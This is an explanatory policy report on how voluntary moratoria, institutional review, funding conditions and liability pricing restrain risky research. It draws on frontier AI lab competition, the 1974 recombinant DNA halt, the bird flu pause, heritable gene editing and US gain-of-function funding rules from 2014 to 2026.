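# Whether voluntary and funder-led review restrains AI researchers who gain locally from shared risks

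## Why researchers may take risks that fall on everyone

Some scientific research carries a small chance of very large harm to people who have no part in it. An altered virus may escape from a laboratory. A company may lose control of a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system it has trained, or criminals may use the system. The people who do such work receive most of its rewards, in publications, grants or profits, while the possible harm falls mostly on strangers. Economists call harm that one party's activity imposes on others a negative externality, and they expect people to take more risk than is good for society when others would suffer most of the harm. For decades, scientists, universities, funders and companies have tried to restrain this kind of research without a law, through agreed halts, review committees and conditions on funding.

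Another objection is that these risks are unfair to the people who bear them. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis for the US National Institutes of Health, Selgelid (2016) examines work that gives organisms new or stronger traits, especially work that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Selgelid treats such a study as harder to justify when its risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit, or when nobody would compensate the victims. On this view, a project can wrong somebody even if its total benefits exceed its total harms. A pandemic that began in one country's laboratory, for example, would also reach people in other countries who had no say in the research.

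### Local benefit and shared risk in numbers

Suppose a project is worth 10 to the lab that runs it and has a 0.1% chance of causing 100,000 in harm. The expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is 100, or ten times the benefit. But suppose the lab would bear only 1% of the harm, for example through illness among its staff and damage to its reputation. Its share of the expected harm is then 1, so it expects to gain 9 overall and goes ahead. The lab could make this choice even if everyone in it was careful and agreed on all of these figures.

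Suppose a rule now forbids the project, and a lab that breaks it has a 20% chance of being caught. The expected penalty is a fifth of the full penalty, so the full penalty must exceed 45 to deter the lab. A penalty just above 45 would not stop a project with the same risk that was worth 50 to the lab, although that project's expected harm is twice its benefit. To make the lab weigh the full 99 in expected harm to outsiders, the penalty would have to be 495.

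A funder has less leverage because it can only withhold money, not impose fines. Losing its money costs the lab at most the difference between that grant and the next best source of funding. If a public agency offers the lab 30 on condition that it drop the project, and a private foundation offers 25 with no such condition, refusing the agency's offer costs the lab 5. The project is worth 9 to the lab, so it takes the foundation's money and continues. It would drop the project only if its best alternative offer were below 21.

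### The unilateralist's curse

Even people who care only about the common good will take too many risks if each of them can act alone, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose that n groups could each run an experiment that would do more harm than good, and that each independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The probability that at least one goes ahead is 1-(1-p)^n. If p is 5%, that probability is 40% with ten groups and 92% with fifty. The group with the most optimistic estimate determines whether the experiment is run, and the more groups there are, the further that estimate tends to lie above the truth.

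In the model behind this formula, each agent's estimate of the project's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value lies one standard deviation of that error below zero, each agent has about a 16% chance of estimating it as positive, and the chance that at least one of four agents mistakenly goes ahead is about 50%. A sensible agent would therefore wait for an estimate well above zero before acting. When true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1, the best threshold is zero for a lone agent, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

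The result assumes that the agents all want what is best for everyone, that the project is worth the same whoever carries it out, that one agent is enough to bring about the whole effect, and that the agents' errors are independent and unbiased. Independence is the doubtful assumption in science, where ten groups may share the same training and blind spots. If they do, they will tend to err together, and the true figure will lie somewhere between 5% and 40%. The assumption that one agent is enough fits the publication of a dangerous method quite well, but it fits less well when the risk grows with each extra lab that takes up the work.

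If any one member of a group can block a project, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group blocks too many projects. A review committee that requires unanimous approval therefore replaces a bias toward going ahead with a bias toward blocking. In simulations by Bostrom and colleagues, a majority vote came close to the best attainable result.

Bostrom and colleagues concede, though, that history may not support their advice. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their peers would have outvoted, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to defend unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that earlier scholars deferred so much to authority that the curse may have done them good, whereas scientists now win honours for being first. The reply is most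 persuasive for irreversible mistakes, such as releasing a virus, and less so for a bad theory, which a scientist can retract.

### Frontier AI labs and the pressure of competition

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Their critics, and many of their own staff, worry about harms that include AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and systems that escape human control. Such companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that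 the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop.

Speed matters because these companies are rivals, and rivalry is a pressure separate from the two above. A lab that fully and correctly understands the shared risk may still press on because it expects a competitor to take its place. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a passage of OpenAI's Charter in which the company feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

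Gan quantifies the two incentives in a model of three labs, in which a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three have at stake. Three labs acting as one would accept a month's delay in return for a 0.25% cut in the accumulated danger. A lab that counts only its own third of the danger would require a 0.75% cut, and one that also stands to lose the commercial prize would require 8.3%. If one lab alone slows to the pace that would suit all three, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a published scenario and sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at an assumed pace. If the chance is 25% instead, the share of the extra risk that Gan attributes to the contest falls from 65%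 to 44%, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the incentives.

Rivals do not always race, however. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that would both go out of business in a disaster. Both race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a firm in the lead will pause out of self-interest. Hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices and responds.

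Evidence from real people is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose in each round between a safe step and an unsafe one that was faster and paid more but raised their chance of a setback. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, contrary to the researchers' registered prediction. Exploratory analysis found that participants chose the unsafe step more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides evidence about rivalry but not about shared harm.

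*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the unilateralist's curse to AI and warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. The original model assumes that everyone acts only for the common good, so it fits companies imperfectly. But profit and rivalry push companies in the same direction as over-optimism, so the problem is probably worse among companies than in the original model.

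### Charging researchers for the harm they risk

If a lab counts only its own share of the expected harm, the obvious remedy is to charge it for the rest. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposed two ways to do this. A government could make labs liable for accidents and require them to buy insurance, with the premium included in the grant budget. Or a central body could estimate the expected harm and charge the lab for it. Under either system, a lab that found a safer method would pay less, and the funder's reviewers would still weigh scientific merit against cost, but the cost would include the risk to the public.

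Research institutions do not always pay for the harm their accidents cause. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped through badly maintained drains at Pirbright, a British animal research site. Prosecutors could not show negligence by any particular party, so they could not seek damages. Farmers, consumers and the government bore the cost.

The main objection is that nobody knows the right price. A study of gain-of-function research commissioned by the US government estimated the risk of accidents, but the records behind such estimates are incomplete. Deliberate misuse is even harder to price, because a court could hardly trace an attack back to one published paper. The largest losses also exceed what any insurer could pay. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a pandemic with hundreds of millions of deaths would bankrupt even the biggest reinsurers (the firms that insure insurers), so the law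 would have to cap liability, and the public would carry the risk above the cap. American nuclear power works roughly this way. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes operators liable without proof of fault and requires them to buy as much insurance as the market sells. Beyond that, they now share more than $10 billion of further costs, which they need not set aside in advance.

Insurance for AI faces the same obstacles. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that a company too small to pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one, and proposes requiring the major AI developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurance can cover losses up to the low tens of billions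 of dollars, and describes larger, society-wide disasters as nearly uninsurable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the classic conditions for insurance, including that someone can assess how likely and how severe a loss would be. Insurers have little evidence for assessing an unprecedented catastrophe.

The existing insurance market is far smaller than the risk. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might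 lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Still, a price can be useful without being exact. In the illustration, any charge above 9 stops the project, although the correct charge is 99. Errors matter most when a project's benefits and harms are nearly equal, because too high a charge would stop good research.

### Review without a law, and with one

If nobody puts a price on a shared risk, somebody has to judge the research itself. Voluntary review is any review or restraint that researchers or companies accept without a legal duty and can leave. It includes the moratorium, an agreed halt to a kind of research for a set time or until researchers meet stated conditions. Institutional review takes place inside the organisation that does the work, for instance in a university committee or a company board. Such a body can see a project early and order staff to stop,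 but it belongs to an organisation that wants the results. Funder-led review makes a grant depend on passing a review or accepting set terms, and researchers who do neither must look for money elsewhere. If a funder temporarily stops paying for a kind of research, that research remains lawful. A law, by contrast, binds everyone in its territory, whoever pays them, and courts can enforce it. These kinds mix in practice, since a funder can require a university to set up a committee, and a law can oblige a company to follow a policy that the company wrote.

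A purely advisory review may do little to bind people, as an episode recounted by Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* shows. In 2005 a US government advisory board on biosecurity considered a paper that *Science* had accepted on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. The board voted unanimously for publication, but the journal's editor-in-chief, Donald Kennedy, then said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. Evans and colleagues point out that scientists need publications for their careers and that journals profit from them, while few people on either side have the security expertise, or the access to secret information, to judge the danger.

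Defenders of scientific autonomy reply that outside control steers researchers away from the most promising questions, and that even an unused power to censor may deter researchers from pursuing them. Repressive governments routinely cite danger when they silence people, so Evans and colleagues take part of this objection seriously and want checks on regulators too. But they see no reason to believe that the value of open science outweighs every possible harm.

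### What review can change

A review can stop a project, change its design, delay it, displace it or leave it unchanged. Stopping the project in the illustration removes 100 in expected harm but loses 10 in benefit. A redesign that cut the chance of disaster to a twentieth of its original level would reduce the expected harm to 5 and keep the benefit, which is better than stopping the project. Delay reduces the harm only if someone uses the time to make the work safer. Displacement, where the work moves to another funder, institution or country, leaves the harm at 100, or raises it if the new hosts are less careful. Farquhar and colleagues worry that rules in only some countries would displace work in this way, though they expect many researchers to prefer to stay at leading laboratories.

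The number of refusals can be a misleading measure of how much review restrains researchers. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 127 life science journals, none of which reported ever having turned down a paper on biosecurity grounds. The journals may have been lax, but there would also be no refusals if dangerous papers were very rare, if authors removed the sensitive details at an editor's request, or if researchers who expected a refusal never began the work. A refusal can also leave the risk unchanged, as when a lab loses a grant and runs the same experiment on private money. Better evidence comes from what researchers had planned before the review, what they did afterwards, and what comparable researchers did who faced no review.

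## Three moratoria called by scientists: recombinant DNA, bird flu and heritable gene editing

Scientists who call a moratorium have to name the experiments they will not do, so a moratorium shows more clearly than most reviews what researchers had planned and then put off. Life scientists have made three well-known calls for moratoria, in 1974 over recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources), in 2012 over bird flu, and from 2015 over changes to human embryos that later generations would inherit. None of these calls had legal force of its own.

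### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the work because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

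The result was a letter to *Science* in July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories asked only for caution in joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, though later accounts often describe a halt to all recombinant DNA research. They set no end date and no penalty. The halt was to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading, and they proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

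Cook-Deegan found no known violation of the voluntary phase of the halt in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission. The National Library of Medicine calls the halt universally observed, but nobody can know that, since nobody inspected laboratories. Still, Boyer and Cohen were among the signatories, and they were giving up a lead in a technique they had developed.

About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and most of the scientists there agreed that recombinant DNA work should resume under strict precautions. The voluntary halt had lasted seven months. A new committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, adopted the draft Asilomar statement as interim rules as soon as the meeting ended. In June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines, which banned some experiments and set a level of containment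 for the rest, from ordinary good laboratory practice up to airlocks and protective clothing. Many experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that would rarely survive outside the laboratory.

Fredrickson, the director of the NIH, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by then the voluntary Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". He was defending a decision to issue the guidelines before finishing an environmental review, so he had a reason to stress the urgency. But he was also better placed than almost anyone to hear what scientists in the laboratories were saying.

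The NIH guidelines turned a voluntary norm into a condition of federal grants. At first they applied only to research that the NIH supported (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Other federal agencies then agreed to make the researchers they funded follow them too. The worst formal penalty was the loss of federal money, a serious threat in a field where the NIH paid for most of the work.

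But enforcement was uneven. In early 1977 two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat genes for insulin and growth hormone using a plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that the NIH had not yet certified. The NIH committee had provisionally approved the plasmid, and Cook-Deegan traces the mistake to news passed on by telephone. But one of the two, Axel Ullrich, learned at a laboratory meeting on February 4 that the plasmid was not certified, and went on to confirm on March 2 that he had the insulin gene. He destroyed the bacteria later that month and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. His laboratory's directors announced the success at a press conference in May and did not mention the breach.

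A reporter for *Science* revealed it in September. By then, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977), other researchers were asking how the group had worked so fast under the rules when a rival group at Harvard was taking much longer. Inquiries by the university and the NIH led to no further action, but in 1995 a federal judge in a patent case cast doubt on their findings. The plasmid turned out to be safe.

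Charles Thomas, a Harvard professor, had helped write the guidelines and openly thought the dangers imaginary. *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form* (Dahl, 1977) reported that the NIH was withholding his recombinant DNA funds because his laboratory lacked its certification. The investigators eventually concluded that Thomas had followed the safety rules and that the problem was bureaucratic. His grants had been on hold for five months, while the San Francisco laboratory, which had broken the rules, went unpunished.

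The only deliberate breach on record came in July 1980. Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), treated two patients with a severe inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, using cells he had exposed to recombinant DNA. A UCLA committee had been considering a similar proposal from him for more than a year and rejected it the day after he finished in Italy. Cline had told the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA. Rumours reached the NIH within a few months, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story that October.

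Cline resigned as head of his department. The NIH withheld $162,283 due under one of his grants, attached conditions to the others and arranged for reviewers of his future applications to see its report on the case. *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), a decision of the federal Departmental Appeals Board, upheld these sanctions two years after the experiments. Cline had paid for the treatments with non-federal money and carried them out abroad, but the guidelines covered any recombinant DNA work sponsored by an institution that took NIH funds, and he still needed the NIH when he returned. The case is weaker evidence that the guidelines deterred people, since Cline went ahead anyway and his more serious offence was against the separate federal rules that protect patients in research.

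Private companies took no NIH money, so they could lawfully ignore the guidelines. In *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, US officials acknowledged that no statute let them impose the guidelines on privately funded laboratories, but noted that they could ask companies to certify compliance in return for faster handling of their patent applications. Johnson reports that most companies chose to comply. They had good reason to, because in 1977 and 1978 members of Congress submitted a dozen bills to regulate the research, some with heavy penalties. There is little evidence of how well the companies complied, since nobody had the power to check. According to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, several had bypassed the NIH committee by the mid-1980s and gone instead to the agencies with legal authority over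 their products.

None of the bills became law, and the NIH relaxed its rules as experiments accumulated without causing illness. In 1981 it exempted most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. Some scientists proposed turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code, but in 1982 the NIH's committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. A few years later, nearly 90% of experiments were exempt.

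### Bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed about half of the people with recorded infections, but it seldom infected humans and did not spread easily between them. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus University in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported altered versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. An accident with such a virus might start a pandemic, and a full account of the work might help somebody start one on purpose. The researchers and their funders replied that the findings would show health officials which natural strains to watch and why they should stockpile vaccines.

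The US advisory board that had backed publication of the 1918 influenza paper first recommended that the journals print both bird flu papers with key details removed. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, officials called the board to a meeting in early 2012 at which it had to choose between full publication and none. NIH director Francis Collins and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had paid for the research, both argued for publication. The board voted to publish revised versions of both papers. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes the objections of one dissenting member, David Relman, who thought the public interest should outweigh the scientific custom of openness. The funder was defending its own decision to pay for the work, although funders are supposed to supply some distance from the researchers.

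In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. The halt was voluntary, and no breach came to light. When US officials asked for more time to write a policy, the researchers extended the halt to about a year. Both papers were published during that time, so whatever the halt's effect on laboratory safety, it did not reduce the risk that someone would misuse the published results.

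In January 2013 the researchers themselves decided to resume work in countries that had settled their rules, declaring that the halt had served its purpose there. They said that laboratories in the United States, or with US funding abroad, should wait for the American policy. The following month, the US health department published seven criteria for funding such work. Researchers outside the US system could therefore restart on their own judgement, while the rest needed their funder's approval. By 2014 scientists had extended this kind of experiment to other strains of bird flu, which the halt had never covered. After a series of laboratory accidents that year, the US government stopped funding some of the research.

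### Heritable gene editing

Long before precise embryo editing was possible, several governments had ruled out genetic changes that a child would pass on. Germany made them a crime. The NIH committee said only that it would not consider such proposals at present, and its refusal applied to little beyond federally supported research. In 1997, Cook-Deegan mentioned a reported pregnancy, apparently at a private institution, from a technique that replaced faulty genes outside the egg's nucleus. He had no direct knowledge of the case. If the report was right, the technique changed the genes a daughter would pass on, yet the committee had no authority to review it because it involved neither recombinant DNA nor federal money.

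The arrival of CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA, made the question urgent. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, strongly discouraged any attempt to use it to produce a child. A separate group wanted a voluntary halt to laboratory research on human reproductive cells as well. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington said that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society had reached broad agreement. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials for serious diseases might one day be acceptable under strict oversight. Scientists therefore widely expected that nobody would go ahead yet, but laboratories had not agreed to follow any single text.

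In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the girls bore the risk of unintended changes to their DNA for very little medical gain. A third child from the experiment was born in 2019.

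The university said it had known nothing and that He Jiankui had been on unpaid leave since February 2018. The hospital named on the ethics approval denied giving it. Chinese investigators concluded that he had forged the approval, raised his own money and avoided supervision. However, STAT, a medical news outlet, reported that the team's documents listed the university and government programmes among its funders. Several American scientists had known something of his plans. One of them, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, learned of the pregnancy by email months before the births, replied that he disapproved, and stayed on as an adviser to one of He Jiankui's companies. Stanford University looked into three faculty members who had been in touch with He Jiankui and cleared them, saying they had raised concerns with him and taken no part in the work.

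In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Chinese rules dating from 2003 already forbade editing embryos for reproduction but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors relied on a general offence. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021.

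Scientists have kept calling for restraint since then. In 2019 eighteen of them, again including Berg, proposed a worldwide moratorium of perhaps five years, and in May 2025 three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy asked for ten. Since late 2015, the US Congress has used the Food and Drug Administration's annual budget to stop the agency from considering applications for trials with edited embryos. But private investors have started to fund the field. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced about $30 million for research on editing embryos to prevent disease. Its backers included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his husband. The company promised not to go further unless it could show that the method was safe. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had looked at working in countries that allow the procedure, including the United Arab Emirates.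 American funders have little leverage over a company with private backers and a willing host country, so its own promise is the main restraint on it.

### Group size and the cost of stopping

One explanation for this record is that scientists honour a moratorium when few people can do the work and they know one another. Eleven people signed the 1974 letter, and the specialists of the day could fit into one conference centre. One virologist estimated in Undark that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest experiments on pathogens. By contrast, thousands of laboratories use CRISPR.

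But the small number of laboratories could explain this pattern even if acquaintance made no difference. If each laboratory had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a moratorium, the chance of at least one breach would be about 1% with twelve laboratories and 63% with a thousand, an example of the unilateralist's curse. Acquaintance also failed to stop He Jiankui, who attended the relevant meetings and confided in prominent scientists. They disapproved but mostly kept quiet. Rumours from Cline's colleagues, by contrast, reached an agency that was funding him and could demand an explanation. Acquaintance seems to have helped most where someone who heard the rumours had the power to act on them.

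Another explanation is that scientists stop only while they lose little by stopping. The 1974 halt was short and let much of the field's research continue. Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their experiments before they called for a pause, and their papers appeared during it. Most geneticists had no plans to make edited babies anyway. Cook-Deegan suspected that scientists would have broken the DNA guidelines more often if the rules had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically suspect. Scientists also gained from restraint. Fredrickson wrote that guidelines would protect their freedom to continue experiments, and The New Atlantis notes that some critics of Asilomar see the whole exercise as an attempt to avoid burdensome government oversight.

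This explanation fits better, though not perfectly. Bird flu researchers planned to stop for two months and stopped for twelve, and some laboratories must have lost time and money. The DNA guidelines barely changed for two and a half years while the science advanced quickly, yet most researchers appear to have complied. By then, however, they could lose their grants for a breach, so their compliance is better evidence about funder-led review than about voluntary restraint. It is also hard to separate the effect of what scientists stood to lose from the effect of the risk they saw. Recombinant DNA came to look safer in the same years that it became more valuable, and either change could explain why scientists wanted the restrictions lifted. The 1974 halt may also have ended simply because the meeting requested alongside it took place and produced rules.

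None of the three cases has a comparison group, so nobody can say how much research the moratoria prevented. Berg had shelved his own experiment three years before he asked anyone else to stop, and other cautious scientists might have done the same without a letter in *Science*. Most researchers who have never edited an embryo for pregnancy had no wish to, or faced laws against it. The number of breaches is also uncertain, because only those that became public are counted. The San Francisco group published its insulin work, and He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, because they wanted the credit. A private clinic with paying patients and no interest in publishing would have good reason to keep a breach secret.

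## US funding conditions on gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2026

Between 2014 and 2026, the US government restricted gain-of-function research first with a funding pause, then with case-by-case review, and finally with a ban on federal support. No other funder has left as full a record of reviewing a shared risk, although officials did much of the reviewing in private.

### The funding pause of 2014

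In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed. The next month researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. Neither accident involved gain-of-function research, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. But they showed that people in respected federal laboratories could make the kind of mistake that might release an altered virus.

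In October 2014 the US government announced a pause in new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses (U.S. Government, 2014). (SARS and MERS are coronavirus diseases that have killed about 10% and 35% of known patients.) The pause applied to projects that officials "reasonably anticipated" would make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the respiratory tract. Researchers could still test natural strains unless they expected the tests to have one of these effects. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

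In answers issued in November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that under the pause, scientists with contracts had to stop the affected work, while those with grants were only asked to stop voluntarily. However, NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) ruled out continuation funding as well as new awards, so a grant holder who ignored the request could expect the money to run out.

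The government also asked researchers with other sponsors to join the pause but set no penalty for refusing, and nobody knows how many joined. Years later, White House officials could not tell GAO how much research of this kind was privately funded.

The NIH first identified 18 projects that might include experiments affected by the pause and asked the scientists in charge to check. The final number was 21. When the pause ended in December 2017, NIH director Francis Collins said that ten of the 21 had eventually received money through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Some of the other 11 continued in another form, because a project could contain both affected and unaffected experiments. In two bird flu projects, the money went to other research within the same awards, according to *Research Reviewed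 Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a public record from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR).

*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, a report by the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, gives some evidence of how the pause changed laboratory work. In it, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the 2011 bird flu experiments, said his group had been using a system without live virus to look for mutations that help bird flu viruses copy themselves in mammalian cells. Now that the pause was over, he would propose testing the mutations in the virus itself. So the pause had kept a leading laboratory from at least one riskier line of work, while a safer version continued.

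Ron Fouchier, who led the other experiment, hoped to resubmit proposals that had been approved before the pause and then put on hold. The American rules did not stop his Dutch laboratory from doing the work with other funding, so his wait suggests that he could not easily replace US money. Paul Duprex of Boston University said that colleagues' experiments were in limbo and that much time was spent justifying them. All three wanted the pause to end and had reason to stress the disruption it caused, but Kawaoka specified what he did and what he had postponed.

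Officials expected to finish their deliberations in less than a year, but the pause lasted more than three. In 2016 the government's biosecurity advisory board concluded that a small subset of gain-of-function research carried enough risk to need extra review, and recommended that officials look for ways to oversee such work regardless of who funded it. The government set up this review, but only for research that the health department might fund.

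### Case-by-case review from 2017

The new review took its name, P3CO, from White House guidance on "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death. Such a pathogen counted as enhanced if someone had made it more transmissible or more virulent. Natural strains did not count as enhanced, however dangerous, and the policy exempted surveillance and vaccine development.

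A proposal first went through ordinary peer review for scientific merit. Reviewers could note that it might involve an enhanced pathogen, but the note did not affect its score. Staff at the funding agency then decided whether any of the proposals they were considering funding fell under the policy. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH most involved in this research, a programme officer looked first and a committee made the decision. If the committee referred a proposal, a group of officials from across the health department assessed its risks, its benefits and the applicants' plan for reducing the risks. The group then gave NIAID a recommendation, which it could reject. NIAID also wrote any safety conditions into the grant and checked that the researchers met them.

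The group used eight criteria, which covered the quality of the science, the competence of the laboratory, the ethics of the project and plans for publishing the results. One required that the potential benefits to society justify the risks. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and critic of the research, thought this too weak because it did not expressly require the benefits to exceed the risks. Another criterion required that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch objected that if the question is whether one particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only a dangerous experiment can answer it with certainty. Such a project would always meet this criterion, he argued, even though the answer would be of little use because every natural strain is different.

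By Collins's account the policy changed little. He called it a way of regularising the exemptions that the NIH had granted during the pause.

The group has reviewed four projects, all referred by NIAID. Two were the bird flu projects whose money had gone to other work during the pause. NIAID referred these in 2018, the group found them acceptable with changes, and NIAID released the funds in 2019 on the condition that the changes be made. GAO checked both awards and found that the conditions, which included extra reporting, matched the group's recommendations. The group also concluded, as Lipsitch had predicted, that neither project could use a safer method that was equally effective.

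NIAID referred the third project, part of a network of influenza research centres, in 2019. Official accounts of the review differ. ASPR records that the group found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed, whereas GAO reported that the group would have accepted the project with further safeguards. NIAID funded only a version without the enhanced-pathogen work, and according to the NIH the researchers switched to other methods. The fourth project, which NIAID referred in 2024, consisted mainly of enhanced-pathogen work, and NIAID did not fund the project.

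The review therefore changed or stopped some of the research in every project that reached it. Its effect on other proposals depended on which ones NIAID chose to refer.

### Why so few projects reached the review

NIAID made only four referrals in seven years. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that between late 2017 and mid-2024 the NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on pathogens and toxins covered by the government's separate policies on dual-use research, meaning research that others could misuse. The comparison shows how much depended on the initial screening, but not how many projects NIAID should have referred, because most of them probably had no prospect of producing a pandemic strain.

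Applicants may have dropped the dangerous experiments themselves. When NIAID's committee found that a proposal needed departmental review, the applicants could accept the review, change or remove the experiments in question, or submit a new proposal. Those who removed the experiments never entered the count of four, although the policy had restrained them. They had good reason to avoid the review, because the two bird flu projects that went through it had lost their funding for the disputed work in 2014 and did not get it back until 2019. The health department has not published how many applicants changed their plans in this way.

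The other possibility is that officials missed projects that belonged in the review. The policy covered research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, almost the same wording as in the 2014 pause, but did not define the phrase. One expert told GAO that some people might take it to mean "more likely than not", and others "certain". An experiment with a 30% chance of producing a pandemic strain would escape review under either reading, though the expected harm could be enormous.

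Officials at the health department and the CDC agreed that the wording left room for subjective interpretation. NIH officials told GAO that it was clear enough, but NIAID had instructed its staff in written guidance to refer doubtful cases. If staff followed that guidance, they probably missed fewer projects than the wording alone would suggest. GAO did not name any project that NIAID should have referred but didn't, so its finding shows that the system could miss cases but not how often it did.

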